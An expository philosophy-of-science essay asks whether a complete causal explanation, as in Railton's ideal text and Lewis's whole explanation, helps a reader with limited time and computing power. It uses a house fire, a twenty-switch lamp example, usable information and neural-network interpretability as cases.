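# Why a complete explanation can fail to increase understanding, and how an explanation is fitted to a question

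## Why-questions, causes and the idea of a complete explanation

In philosophy of science, a complete explanation of an event describes all its causes, near and remote, and how each one led to its effect. Nobody has given such an explanation, even of a trivial event, and nobody expects to. The idea serves as a standard. On this view, a scientific or everyday explanation counts as an explanation because it supplies part of the complete one. The two main versions of this view come from Peter Railton (1981) and David Lewis (1986).

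The idea of a complete explanation remains in dispute. The main disagreement is over whether knowing the whole truth about an event would help a reader with limited time and memory understand it better. The question now has practical importance because of artificial neural networks, computer systems that even their makers understand poorly, although every number inside them can be inspected.

### The causes of a house fire

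Suppose a house burns down one night. An investigator finds that a chair leg had frayed a lamp cord and that a spark from the cord had set fire to a curtain hanging against it. The insurer accepts this and closes the file. The explanation is perfectly good, but it leaves out nearly all of the causes. The mains power was on, and the air contained oxygen. The tenant had moved the smoke alarm's battery to a radio, and she slept through the first ten minutes of the fire. The landlord had been putting off the rewiring for six years. Earlier causes include the factory that made the cord, the tenant's decision to move to that town, and her parents' meeting. If any one of these had been missing, the house would very probably still be standing.

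Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) uses the example of a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, and so on back, perhaps without end. The causal chains fork as well as merge. For example, the childhood that made the driver reckless led both to his drinking and to his neglected tyre. If time is continuous, there are always more links between any two, so even a chain traced back as far as possible can have gaps. There is also no single right way to count causes. The baldness of the tyre consists of the baldness of its inner half and the baldness of its outer half, and an investigator may list this as one cause or two. When one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the upbringing, Lewis thinks they agree about the causes of the crash and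 differ only over which matters most for a particular inquiry.

A why-question asks for an explanation of an event or fact, which philosophers call the *explanandum*. In Lewis's sense, the causal history of an event consists of the event itself and everything it causally depends on, directly or step by step. Dependence here is counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form as "If A had not occurred, C would not have occurred".

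Knowing that something happened is different from understanding why it happened. A neighbour who watched a house burn down could describe the fire accurately, minute by minute, and have no idea what started it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, which may describe a species correctly in every detail without explaining how the species develops or why it behaves as it does.

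A structural causal model makes causal dependence exact. It consists of a list of variables and, for each variable that the model accounts for, an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. For the fire, let each variable be 1 if the thing in question holds and 0 if it does not. Four values come from outside the model: the cord is frayed (C), the power is on (P), the curtain touches the cord (T), the alarm has a battery (B). Four equations give the rest:

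- a spark jumps: S = C × P
- a fire starts: F = S × T
- the alarm rings: R = F × B
- the fire destroys the house: D = F × (1 − R)

On the night in question C, P and T were 1 and B was 0, so S = 1, F = 1, R = 0 and D = 1. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the equations as they are. If we set B to 1, as if someone had put the battery back, the fire still starts, but the alarm rings and D is 0, because the last equation assumes that the tenant wakes up and puts the fire out. Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. Silence from an alarm with a good battery is evidence that there is no fire, but silencing the alarm by smashing it doesn't affect whether there is a fire.

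Eight variables leave out much of what happened that night. One could add the landlord and the oxygen as variables, and replace each equation with a more detailed set, down to the chemistry of burning cotton. The account would be complete only when there was nothing true left to add.

### Railton's ideal explanatory text

The idea grew out of trouble with an earlier theory, the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "having to do with laws"), most influentially stated by Carl Hempel. On this model, an explanation is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the argument needs. The premises entail the explanandum, the thing to be explained. Railton gives an example in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*. The fact that someone heated a piece of copper wire does not by itself entail that the wire's electrical resistance increased,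 but it does when combined with the generalisation that the resistance of copper wire always increases with temperature.

Hardly anyone explains things this way. Michael Scriven, a critic of the model, gave the example of a man who says that his knee hitting the desk caused the inkwell to tip over. This sounds like a complete answer, yet it mentions no law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" here is tacitly claiming that some law connects such blows with falling inkwells.

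In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) kept the law-based derivation but no longer required explainers to produce it. Instead, they give information about the derivation.

Railton starts with chance events. A nucleus of uranium-238 emits an alpha particle during an interval of length t. The probability of this is 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the decay constant of uranium-238, provided that no outside radiation strikes the nucleus. The full explanation first derives this law from quantum theory. It then states the law, the fact that this was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus, and the conclusion that it had that probability of decaying. A note in brackets adds that it did decay. The note does not follow from the rest, and should not, because the decay happened by chance. Uranium-238 has a mean life of 6.5 billion years, so the probability of decay in any one year is about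 1.5 in ten billion. Railton does not regard so low a probability as a defect, because an explanation that made an improbable event look probable would be wrong.

For a causal process such as the fire, the ideal text is a connected series of law-based accounts that covers every node and link in the network of causes leading up to the explanandum. It describes the mechanisms in full detail, derives every law it uses, and extends to every level of analysis, treating the cord as a household object, as copper strands and as electrons. Railton includes mechanisms because physicists do. Besides solving an equation, their textbook accounts of alpha decay model the nucleus as a well with walls of energy around it and show how a particle can tunnel through. He thinks it implausible to treat all this as decoration around the "real" explanation.

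Such a text would be infinite if time had no beginning or can be divided endlessly, and Railton says it could never be written down. In his view, scientists aim to be able to produce any part of it, and they divide that work among themselves. A cosmologist may want to know where a chemist's reagents originally came from, and a geologist how they came to lie where they do in the earth's crust, though the chemist may care about neither question.

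A statement carries explanatory information about an event if it would enable someone who understands all the terms in the ideal text, but knows nothing of its contents, to answer questions about the text and so be less uncertain about what it contains. This definition yields a scale, with no sharp line between explanation and non-explanation. The remark that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock nearby contains uranium ranks fairly low. Now suppose a weedkiller lowers a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next day from 0.9999 to 0.05, and one sprayed plant is still alive a day later. Saying that the plant was in the poisoned state, had a 0.05 chance of surviving and survived by luck ranks higher, because it conveys that chance was at work, what the main factor was, and an exact probability. A physics monograph would rank higher still.

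Explanatory information need not identify a cause. A historian might hold that a world war would have broken out even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. If the claim is correct, it is explanatory information in Railton's sense, because it concerns how sensitive the outcome was to one of its causes. Railton treats the statistical explanation of why gases settle near equilibrium in the same way. Nobody knows the molecules' starting positions, but physicists can show that a very wide range of them leads to the same result. A brief, abstract statement can therefore carry information that a long list of particular causes does not make obvious.

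Railton admits that his definition provides no measure of how much explanatory information a statement carries. The mathematical theory of information does not supply one, because it deals with how rare signals are and not with what they are about. By his definition, even the statement that the ideal text for a decay is more than a hundred English words long provides explanatory information. Railton accepts this and puts the statement at the very bottom of the scale. The ranking is therefore clear in easy cases, such as when one true statement implies another, but vague in many others.

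### Lewis's whole explanation

Lewis leaves out the derivations. His main thesis is that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which contains events and relations of causal dependence but no arguments. The strongest true proposition about that history is the whole truth on the subject, and Lewis calls it the whole explanation. He adds that nobody is ever likely to know that much, let alone convey it to anyone.

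Partial explanations take many forms. An explainer can name a cause, trace a chain of causes, or say only that the process involved negative feedback, without knowing what fed back. Negative information counts as well. If a CIA man is present when a head of state drops dead, "just coincidence" is explanatory information because it rules out a plot. Lewis thinks there is some information even in a stock example of an empty explanation, the doctor's claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". It rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and that opium merchants secretly give the patients a real sedative.

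Hempel had compared a causal statement without its laws to a note saying that a treasure lies hidden somewhere: helpful, but no treasure. Lewis changes the picture. A shipwreck has scattered the treasure over the sea floor, nobody will find all of it, and each coin is both money in the pocket and a clue to where the next ones may be. Explanation in his view is something that people have more or less of. He extends this, with a "might", to understanding. To understand why an event took place might just be to possess explanatory information about it, so that whoever has more of it understands better. (He also lists several ways in which true explanatory information can fail to satisfy the person who receives it.)

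Lewis thinks his view differs little from Railton's. One difference he still sees is that Railton counts information about laws as itself part of explanatory information, while Lewis does not. He doubts that anyone could settle this disagreement, since in practice nobody learns about causes without learning about laws.

A harder problem for the thesis is whether every explanation of an event concerns its causes. Railton suggested the case of a collapsing star that stops collapsing because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum mechanics under which certain particles cannot share a state. As the case is described, nothing pushes back against the collapse; the star has no further state to enter. Lewis answers that this is causal information of an unexpected, negative sort: the stopping had no causes apart from the causes of the collapse. His answer is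 consistent, but it uses "information about causes" very broadly, and a reader who came to the case without the thesis in mind might well say that the law explains why the collapse stopped.

Both men wanted the idea of a complete account so that a short answer could count as a real explanation without being complete. Lewis challenges his readers to pick an event they think they understand and write out a full derivation of it from laws they can be moderately sure are correct. Almost nobody can do this. If only a full derivation counted as an explanation, earlier generations, who seldom had the laws quite right, would have explained nothing, but Lewis thinks it is plain that they explained a good deal.

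The complete account also provides an objective standard. A statement carries explanatory information if it is right about the causes, whether or not anyone recognises this. Hempel's treatment of statistical explanation lacked such a standard. It made the correctness of an explanation relative to what people knew at the time, with the odd result that ignorance could make an explanation correct.

Neither Railton nor Lewis proposed that anyone should recite a complete explanation. Railton says explicitly that explainers fit what they provide to the needs of the context, and that a person who could supply unlimited explanatory information would have no need to flaunt it. A complete explanation would make a dreadful answer to a question, but that is no objection to either of them. The claim most open to objection is probably Lewis's suggestion that having more explanatory information means understanding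 better.

### What "complete" can mean

An explanation can be complete in the sense of including every cause or in the sense of including every level of detail. An account of the fire might list every cause back to the tenant's grandparents but describe them all in household terms, without mentioning electrons. Another might follow the spark down to the last electron but begin only one minute before it jumped. Railton's text is complete in both senses by definition. Lewis's whole explanation includes every cause, and it also includes much fine detail because he allows that the parts of a cause can themselves be causes.

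Many why-questions contrast what happened with an alternative, as when someone asks why the house burned down rather than merely filling with smoke. In another sense, a complete explanation would answer every such question, but even the ideal text can lack some of these answers. Railton and Lewis agree that if a uranium nucleus decays today by chance, the complete account gives no reason why it decayed today rather than next year, because there is none. The text also gives no reasons for fundamental laws and brute facts. Railton's example is that current physics offers no reason why there is positive but no negative gravity, although electric charge comes in both kinds.

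In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), Hempel doubted that a complete explanation of a concrete event made sense. To explain the eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79 completely, one would have to explain every aspect of it, including the path of the lava, its temperature and pressure at every point, the fate of each person and animal, the display of some victims' remains in a museum in Naples, and the books written about the eruption. Hempel sees no clear way to mark off any facts as *not* aspects of the event, and he concludes that asking for a complete explanation is pointless. People can instead explain a fact that a sentence states, such as that the eruption lasted for so many hours.

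We can judge whether an explanation is complete once a sentence states what it has to explain, and the same explanation can be complete for one sentence and incomplete for another. In Hempel's example, someone heats and stretches a copper rod at the same time, and the rod gets longer. The heating, together with the law that copper expands when heated, fully explains why the rod got longer. So does the stretching, together with its own law. Neither explains why the rod got longer *by that amount*, because that requires both factors and a law for their joint effect.

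Part of Hempel's first objection does not apply to Lewis and Railton. The museum display is an effect of the eruption, not part of its causal history, so the complete account need not include it. Railton in any case defines his text for a stated fact. Hempel also objects to explanatory closure, in which an account contains an explanation of every fact and law that it uses. Closure leads to an infinite regress, and Hempel thinks that anyone who looks for it misunderstands explanation. Railton's text stops at the fundamental laws. It does continue forever along the chain of causes, but it can serve as a standard without anyone finishing it. Hempel's first objection does hold to the extent that Lewis speaks of explaining events in the ordinary sense, such as battles, deaths and kisses. "The fire" has no definite set of causes until someone says which fact about it is in question, because its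 starting and its spreading so fast do not have all the same causes.

### Explanations as facts in the world

Hempel distinguished two meanings of "explanation". The first is relative to a person. He recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house went cold in winter whenever he watched television. It was enough to tell the man that the set stood directly under the thermostat, warming it and shutting off the heating. The same sentence would have been useless to somebody who had never heard of thermostats. The second meaning, which interested Hempel more, does not depend on the person, just as a mathematical proof is valid or invalid whoever reads it.

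Many philosophers have since gone further and argued that explanations are not linguistic. On the *ontic* view (from the Greek for "being"), an explanation is a set of facts in the world, and what people say and write reports those facts. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, argues for this view by distinguishing four ways scientists use "explain" when they talk about the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. A teacher named Jon explains the action potential to his class. The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane also explains it, as does a set of equations called the Hodgkin–Huxley model and, at a stretch, the representation in Jon's head. Craver tests whether these uses differ by combining them in one sentence. It makes no sense to say that Jon and the ions explain the action potential, because the ions produce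 the pulse and Jon only describes it.

Craver then argues that the use of "explanation" for facts in the world comes first. Suppose Jon tells his students that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse. They follow him perfectly and repeat it in the exam. Jon has communicated well, but his explanation fails because it does not match what goes on in nerve cells. Craver says that questions about how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture are interesting, but "downstream" from the question of what explains what.

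Michael Strevens takes a similar position. A review of his book *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes him as treating an explanation as "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered". Understanding is then a relation to those facts. In an essay on the book, also titled *Depth*, Strevens (2011) takes understanding to be a matter of knowing correct scientific explanations.

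The black-hole lecture establishes that a report must fit the facts to be a correct explanation, but not that fitting the facts is the difficult part. Craver mentions another of Jon's lectures, which is accurate throughout and leaves the class completely confused. On the ontic view, we can say little about that lecture except that it was true. The view also changes what completeness means. Railton's ideal is a text and Lewis's is a proposition, and either could in principle leave something out. If the explanation of the fire consists of the actual causes, nothing is ever missing from it, and only reports can be more or less complete. Craver grants that these structures are often too complex and too full of obscuring detail to communicate directly, so somebody has to choose what goes into the report.

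### Neural networks

Most of the causes at work in a fire or a nerve cell are inaccessible, but in an artificial neural network all of them are available, within limits. Such a network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. For instance, it may turn a passage of text, encoded as numbers, into a probability for each possible next word. It consists of layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number x it receives by a factor w, adds the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum, so its output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The factors are the network's *weights*. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. The *activations* are the units' outputs a for a particular input. They change from input to input, while the trained network's weights stay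 the same.

A large language model has billions of weights, and anyone who has the file can read every one of them. They can also record every activation, or set one to a different value and see what happens to the output, which is an intervention in the same sense as in the smoke alarm example. The network's arithmetic is in effect a structural causal model with all its equations written out. It contains every cause of a given output inside the network, at the level of single numbers, but not the training history or any higher-level description, such as which group of units, if any, keeps track of the subject of a sentence. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to derive such higher-level descriptions from the numbers. Researchers look for the parts of a network that matter for some behaviour, work out what each part does and how the parts fit together, and try to state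 the result in terms a person can follow.

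## The argument that a complete account leaves a finite reader no better off

Researchers can read every number in a neural network and still have most of their work ahead of them. Something similar might hold for any event. Suppose a library acquired the ideal text for the house fire, complete down to the electrons in the lamp cord. A visitor who wants to know why the smoke alarm stayed silent still has to find the passage about the battery, and it isn't obvious that this would take less time than a walk through the ruins. The worry concerns a *finite reader*, meaning anyone with limited time, memory and computing power. As an argument it runs:

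1. A complete account contains the answer to every why-question about the event.
2. It is the same text whichever question a reader asks, so nothing in it marks the answer to this one.
3. A finite reader must therefore search it.
4. That search is the same work as investigating the event or system itself.
5. So possession of the complete account leaves a finite reader no better off.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. It is a reconstruction from Railton, Lewis and their critics, and the critics stop short of the conclusion. Angela Potochnik probably comes nearest. In *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First*, she imagines a defender of Lewis who treats the whole explanation as a store of facts about what depends on what, from which scientists draw their actual explanations. She answers that such a store would have very little to do with how scientists explain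 things and would give them no guidance. Her target is a philosophical theory, though, and not the amount of work a reader has to do. (On her own view unwanted detail does worse than waste time, since it can make an explanation wrong.)

### Support for the premises

Premise 1 must exclude questions about chance events that have no answer. "Contains the answer" is also ambiguous. Nickel (2010), in *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, points out that if someone asks who Bill Clinton is and wants to hear that he was the 42nd president, "Bill Clinton is the guy at the bar" may not answer the question even if it is true. Whether a true sentence counts as an answer depends on what the questioner has in mind. A complete account therefore contains every true sentence about the causes that could serve as an answer, but not the fact that a particular sentence answers a particular person's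 question.

Defenders of the complete account, as well as its critics, say that the ideal text stays the same for every question. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science who wanted to build on Railton's idea, wrote that the ideal text "is not affected by pragmatic considerations", by which he meant the interests and circumstances of the people asking. Lloyd and Anderson quote this remark in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) and point out that the ideal text by design omits *salience*, the features of an occasion that make one relevant factor matter more to a questioner than another.

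Lloyd and Anderson also argue that the idea of an ideal text makes no difference to scientific practice. They compare it with Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory, on which the context of a question settles which scientifically relevant factors count as explanatory. Scientists who followed either theory would reject the same requests, such as one for an astrological explanation of President Kennedy's death. They would also give the same explanations and judge them equally good, because under both theories they can judge relevance only by current science. This argument concerns a text that nobody has. A reader who had one could use it to find errors in current science, which is some reason to doubt that having it would be worthless.

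There is little dispute that readers need to search a complete account for the relevant causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites psychological work according to which people have to select among causes to cut long causal chains down to a size they can think about. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further and treats the choice of which causal information to include or leave out as what makes one explanation better than another. If that is right, a text that includes everything lacks this merit, because nobody has selected what to include.

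An early form of premise 4 appears in Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), in which a traveller describes a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers objected that it would cover the fields and shut out the sunlight, so his countrymen now use the country itself as its own map, which he says does nearly as well. The joke depends on the map reproducing everything without any selection. The claim that a complete account of causes is like this map needs testing more than any other part of the argument.

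### Twenty switches and a lamp

A small example lets us count the reader's work exactly. A box has 20 switches and a lamp, and the lamp is on exactly when one particular switch is on. The complete account of the lamp's behaviour is a table that lists every combination of switch positions and whether the lamp is on or off for each. Each switch has two positions, so the table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows. A visitor wants to know which switch controls the lamp.

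An experimenter who knows that exactly one of 20 switches controls a lamp can find it by testing about half of the remaining candidates at a time. She turns on only switches 1 to 10. The lamp lights, so the switch is among those ten. With only 1 to 5 on, the lamp stays dark, which leaves 6 to 10. With only 6, 7 and 8 on, it lights. With only 6 and 7 on, it lights again. With only 6 on, it stays dark, so switch 7 controls the lamp. Five tests are always enough, but four can't guarantee an answer because their results can come out in only 16 ways, too few to distinguish 20 switches.

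A reader with the table can do the same by looking up those five rows. He can also pick the rows in advance. He writes the switch numbers in binary with five digits, so that 7 becomes 00111. He looks up the row in which every switch with a 1 in the first place is on and the rest are off, then does the same for the second place, and so on. The five results are off, off, on, on, on, which gives 00111, or switch 7. But in the worst case he needs at least five look-ups, for the same reason that the experimenter needs at least five tests, so the table's million rows save him no steps.

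If the experimenter and the reader don't know that only one switch matters, the lamp might follow switch 7 in all but one of the million settings, where some combination of the other switches keeps it dark. To rule this out, the experimenter has to try every setting and the reader has to check every row. At one row per second without stopping, this takes about 12 days. If they accept less than certainty, random sampling works equally well for both. If the lamp departed from switch 7 in at least 1 per cent of the rows, 300 rows picked at random would all miss the exceptions with a probability of at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

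The sentence "the lamp follows switch 7" ends the search at once. It contains no fact that the table lacks, since the sentence implies every row of the table and the whole table implies the sentence. It helps because the reader can use it without doing anything further to it. (He does have to trust whoever wrote it. If he doesn't, the table becomes useful again, because he can check the sentence against as many rows as he likes.)

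The table is only one sort of complete account, and a rather unfavourable one, because it lists what the lamp does in every situation but omits the mechanism. Railton's text covers every level of detail, so it would include the wiring diagram, in which a single wire runs from switch 7 to the lamp, and probably the sentence itself. The reader would then have to find the sentence among everything else, rather than derive it as the table requires. The table also grows much faster than the diagram as switches are added. For 300 switches, it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no computer could read it through, but the wiring diagram would still fit on one large sheet. Some of the reader's burden therefore comes from the table's format rather than from completeness.

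### Indexes and levels

An encyclopedia, like a complete account, is the same text for everyone, and nothing in it marks the article that answers a particular question. A reader still finds the article in under a minute because the entries are in alphabetical order. Twenty comparisons are enough to find any entry in a sorted list of a million. The fact that nothing marks the answer therefore does not by itself show that the reader must search, at least if searching means reading at random or from beginning to end.

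The switch table already has an order of this kind. Five look-ups are enough only because a reader who knows a setting can go straight to its row. But the table has no index by influence, with one entry per switch saying whether the lamp ever depends on it. For a reader who wants to know which switch matters, that index would be far more useful than the rows. Somebody has to compile it, though, and unless they already know something about the box, proving that switch 3 never matters means comparing every row in which it is off with the matching row in which it is on, which takes the whole table. The visitor can then get the answer from the index alone, because the compiler has already done the explaining.

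An index also helps only with the questions its compiler foresaw. Readers might ask about pairs of switches, or about what any group of switches can do while the others stay fixed. Twenty switches form more than a million groups, so an index to all such questions would be at least as long as the table and would itself need an index.

How well a single index could serve everyone depends on why people take only quite specific information as explanatory on a particular occasion. Nickel describes a debate in which all sides accept that people are this selective, but disagree over how much of the selectivity comes from general rules about explanation and how much from people's interests at the time. If it comes mostly from general rules, an editor could mark the explanatory passages in the complete account once for all readers, but if it comes mostly from interests, different readers need different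 markings. Encyclopedias succeed partly because people ask much the same things about volcanoes or Portugal, so in practice a single index probably works better for common questions than for unusual ones.

The sciences already provide a rough index, since a reader can look up the chemistry of burning cotton in one place and the law on landlords in another. In the introduction to *Levels of Explanation*, Robertson and Wilson (2024) suggest a finer one. They model a level of explanation as a class of question-and-answer pairs that belong together. A lightning strike explains a bushfire at the level of weather, climate change explains the same fire at the level of climate, and the two explanations don't compete. They also describe a child who asks why, gets an answer, frowns and repeats the question word for word. She understood the answer but wants one at another level, so elaborating the first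 answer won't help. If a complete account were arranged by level, her parent could find the answer at any given level, but would still have to work out which level she wanted.

The defence of the complete account therefore succeeds against premise 2 as it stands, but it does so by giving the reader an index as well as the account. Neither Railton's definition nor Lewis's requires an index, and an index adds no truths about the causes of the fire. Two accounts could be equally complete while one was easy to use and the other unusable, so the difference between them must come from something other than completeness.

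### Reading and experimenting

Searching the account can take much less time and effort than investigating the system, even though the reader and the experimenter take the same five steps. An experimenter might need a day to set up each test, while the reader turns a page. The claim that the two are the same work is therefore false if "work" means time or effort.

Experiments are also noisy. Suppose a loose contact makes the lamp give the wrong result in one test out of ten, at random. Five single tests then identify the right switch with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the experimenter repeats each test five times and takes the majority result, she gets each of the five results right about 99 per cent of the time and identifies the right switch about 96 per cent of the time, but this takes 25 tests. The reader can still identify the switch with certainty in five look-ups.

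An experimenter can't manipulate every part of a system. A few of the switches might be behind a locked panel, where nobody can set them, but the table still has rows for them. Past events are the extreme case, since nobody can rerun the house fire with the battery in the alarm. An investigator has to reason from scorch marks and the tenant's memory, and some of the evidence burned. The complete account records what depended on what that night, so a reader can look up facts that no investigation could now recover. A historian who got the complete account of the outbreak of a war would be much better off, even without an index.

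A complete account can also help with the next question. Someone who suspects an exception can check the table used to identify switch 7, without spending another hour at the box. They can also check other people's explanations against the complete account.

Premise 4 therefore fails, and so does the conclusion that the reader is no better off. A weaker conclusion survives, about the number of steps rather than the effort each step takes. Replacing a system with a complete record of its behaviour does not lower the number of entries someone has to inspect to answer a question, which computer scientists call the question's *query complexity*. Prior knowledge lowers it (such as knowing that only one switch matters), as does earlier work organising the record around the question. A complete account gives a finite reader something better to investigate, but does not settle how much investigation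 remains.

How much a complete account helps then depends on where the difficulty lies. For the house fire, most of the difficulty is in getting the facts, and the account removes it. For a neural network, the facts are already exact and easy to get, as they were for the researchers who studied a simulated microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience. In such cases, the investigators already have nearly everything that a complete account at the level of parts could tell them about the system's inner workings, so the original argument is nearly right about these cases.

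### Readers without limits, and human readers

None of this is a problem for a reader with unlimited computing power, and the standard formal definitions of explanation assume such a reader. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl discuss paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. A doctor who knows the causal model of the disease and knows that a patient has paresis "does not need an explanation of why", because she already knows that the patient must have had syphilis. Someone who is unsure of the model needs to learn something about how the causes work, as well as the relevant facts of the case. In the switch example, "the lamp follows switch 7" is information about how the causes work, and "switch 7 is on" is a fact of the case.

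*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) also treats an agent's state of knowledge as the set of situations the agent considers possible, and what counts as an explanation depends on that set. Only one table is possible for the owner of the switch table, and in it the lamp follows switch 7. He therefore counts as knowing everything about the switches, including that fact, even if he has never opened the book. The definition is reasonable for its purpose, but it treats everything that follows from a person's knowledge as already known, and the argument about finite readers is about how much work it takes to draw those consequences.

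Human readers also have difficulty knowing when to stop. Nicholas Rescher argued that, because of "the finitude of human intellect", we cannot judge an explanation's adequacy by its completeness. People still judge some explanations to be more complete than others, and Korman and Khemlani tested how they do so in *How people detect incomplete explanations*. They proposed that an explanation seems complete when a person can hold it in mind as a single possibility, such as an unbroken chain in which A causes B and B causes C. In their first experiment, 51 people rated explanations of invented events from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Two-link chains scored 3.56 on average, explanations in which two separate causes each produced the effect scored 3.02, and those in which one cause produced two effects scored 2.84. In a second, preregistered experiment, 50 people gave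 lower scores, but the three types ranked in the same order.

Contrary to the prediction, a single link (A causes C) scored only 2.71, even though it is easy to hold in mind. People seem to also want to know what causes A.

As Korman and Khemlani recognise, any causal explanation can be elaborated further, even one that people rate as complete. The materials were artificial and the samples small, so it would be rash to infer much about readers of long texts. But if the pattern holds for them, someone searching the account of the house fire might feel finished on reaching the chain from frayed cord to spark to curtain, and less sure after adding the missing alarm battery as a separate factor. Their feeling of completeness would then depend on how the causes they had found were connected, and would be a poor sign that they could stop searching.

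### Information that a limited reader can use

Information theory has a result that appears to say that the sentence about switch 7 is worth no more than the table. Let Y be the thing a person wants to know, X the data that bear on it, and Z anything that someone computes from X alone. The *data processing inequality* states that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning the other. No amount of sorting, summarising or calculation can add information about Y that the data lacked. If all 20 switches are equally likely to be the one that matters, the reader begins with log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits of uncertainty. The table removes all of it, and so does the sentence. The two come out equal.

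Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could extract from data, which can be far more than a real reader could. In most public-key encryption systems, for example, an intercepted message and the public key together determine the original text. An eavesdropper with both therefore has all the information about the text in Shannon's sense, but can't recover it in practice because the computation would take too long.

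Xu, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a set V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f takes the data x and gives a probability to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains for such a reader is the lowest average surprise that any permitted predictor can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

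(Strictly it is an infimum, a limit that the predictors may approach without reaching.) The usable information in X about Y is the difference that the data make:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no data) − H_V(Y | X).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. When V is smaller, the data processing inequality can fail, so a computation can increase the information the reader can use.

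The switch example shows by how much. Let V be the set of predictors that can look up at most k rows before they give their probabilities, and count reading the sentence as one look-up. With the best choice of rows, the usable information in bits is:

| Look-ups allowed | From the table | From the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.32 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 4.32 |
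| 5 | 4.32 | 4.32 |

A reader who can make only one look-up gets more than four times as much from the sentence as from the table. At five look-ups the advantage is gone. Whether the sentence is more informative therefore depends on the reader's limits. The same calculation shows why an index is useful. If the sentence is placed at random among a million pages of unrelated facts, a reader who can open five pages without an index has a five-in-a-million chance of seeing it. Its usable information for that reader is practically zero, although it is in the text.

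Xu and colleagues require that for any prediction a reader can make, V also includes a predictor that makes that same prediction whatever the data are. The reader can therefore always ignore the data without penalty, so having data is never worse than having none. Real readers, however, have to read a paragraph to find out that it is irrelevant, and it may mislead or tire them. The theory supports the claim that a complete account may contain very little that its reader can use, but not the stronger claim that the account would leave the reader worse off than having no account at all.

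Later work has moved from one given question to what a reader can learn from data in general. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi and colleagues, 2026) treats the rule that deterministic processing can't create information as one of three apparent paradoxes that arise from assuming observers have unlimited computing power. It defines *epiplexity* as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. This measure fits a reader who doesn't yet know what to ask better than usable information about a chosen Y does. Neither measure settles whether a reader who has extracted the structure understands it, since both concern prediction and learning.

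### Knowing everything and missing the pattern

Two well-known thought experiments suggest that the problem might go beyond limited computing power. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of everything, and so could see the future as plainly as the past. In his book *Depth*, under the heading "Laplacean blindness," Strevens discusses the suspicion that such an intellect might calculate everything and still fail to see what explains it.

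In his essay on the book, Strevens separates two senses in which people call an explanation deep. It may go far down towards the physical level, or it may be strikingly general, attributing the event to an abstract, almost mathematical state of affairs instead of to very particular starting conditions. The Laplacean intellect's explanation has all the physical depth there is. On his theory, it gains generality only if the intellect also works out which details made a difference to the event and discards the rest. In the lamp example, the intellect would have to notice that the result would have been the same however the other 19 switches were set.

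On Strevens's theory, facts about what makes a difference follow from the causal facts that the intellect already has. Its blindness consists in not having worked them out, which it could do whenever it chose. The theory therefore doesn't imply that physics has left something out. This fits both premise 1 of the argument, that the answers are all there, and the weaker conclusion.

In *True Believers* (1981), Daniel Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour particle by particle, without ever thinking of people as having beliefs or desires. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. They do not see that countless other movements, even by other brokers, could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett concludes that the Martians have missed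 something objective, because buying shares is a real pattern in what they observed, and not a convenience for humans, who cannot track every particle.

His later paper *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The switch table passes this test, because five words can replace its million entries. Most tables of that size would fail. The last column can be filled in 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways, and almost all of them have no description much shorter than the column itself. If the box had one of those tables, no sentence could summarise it for the reader, and the complete account would be the best explanation of the box as a whole that anyone could give.

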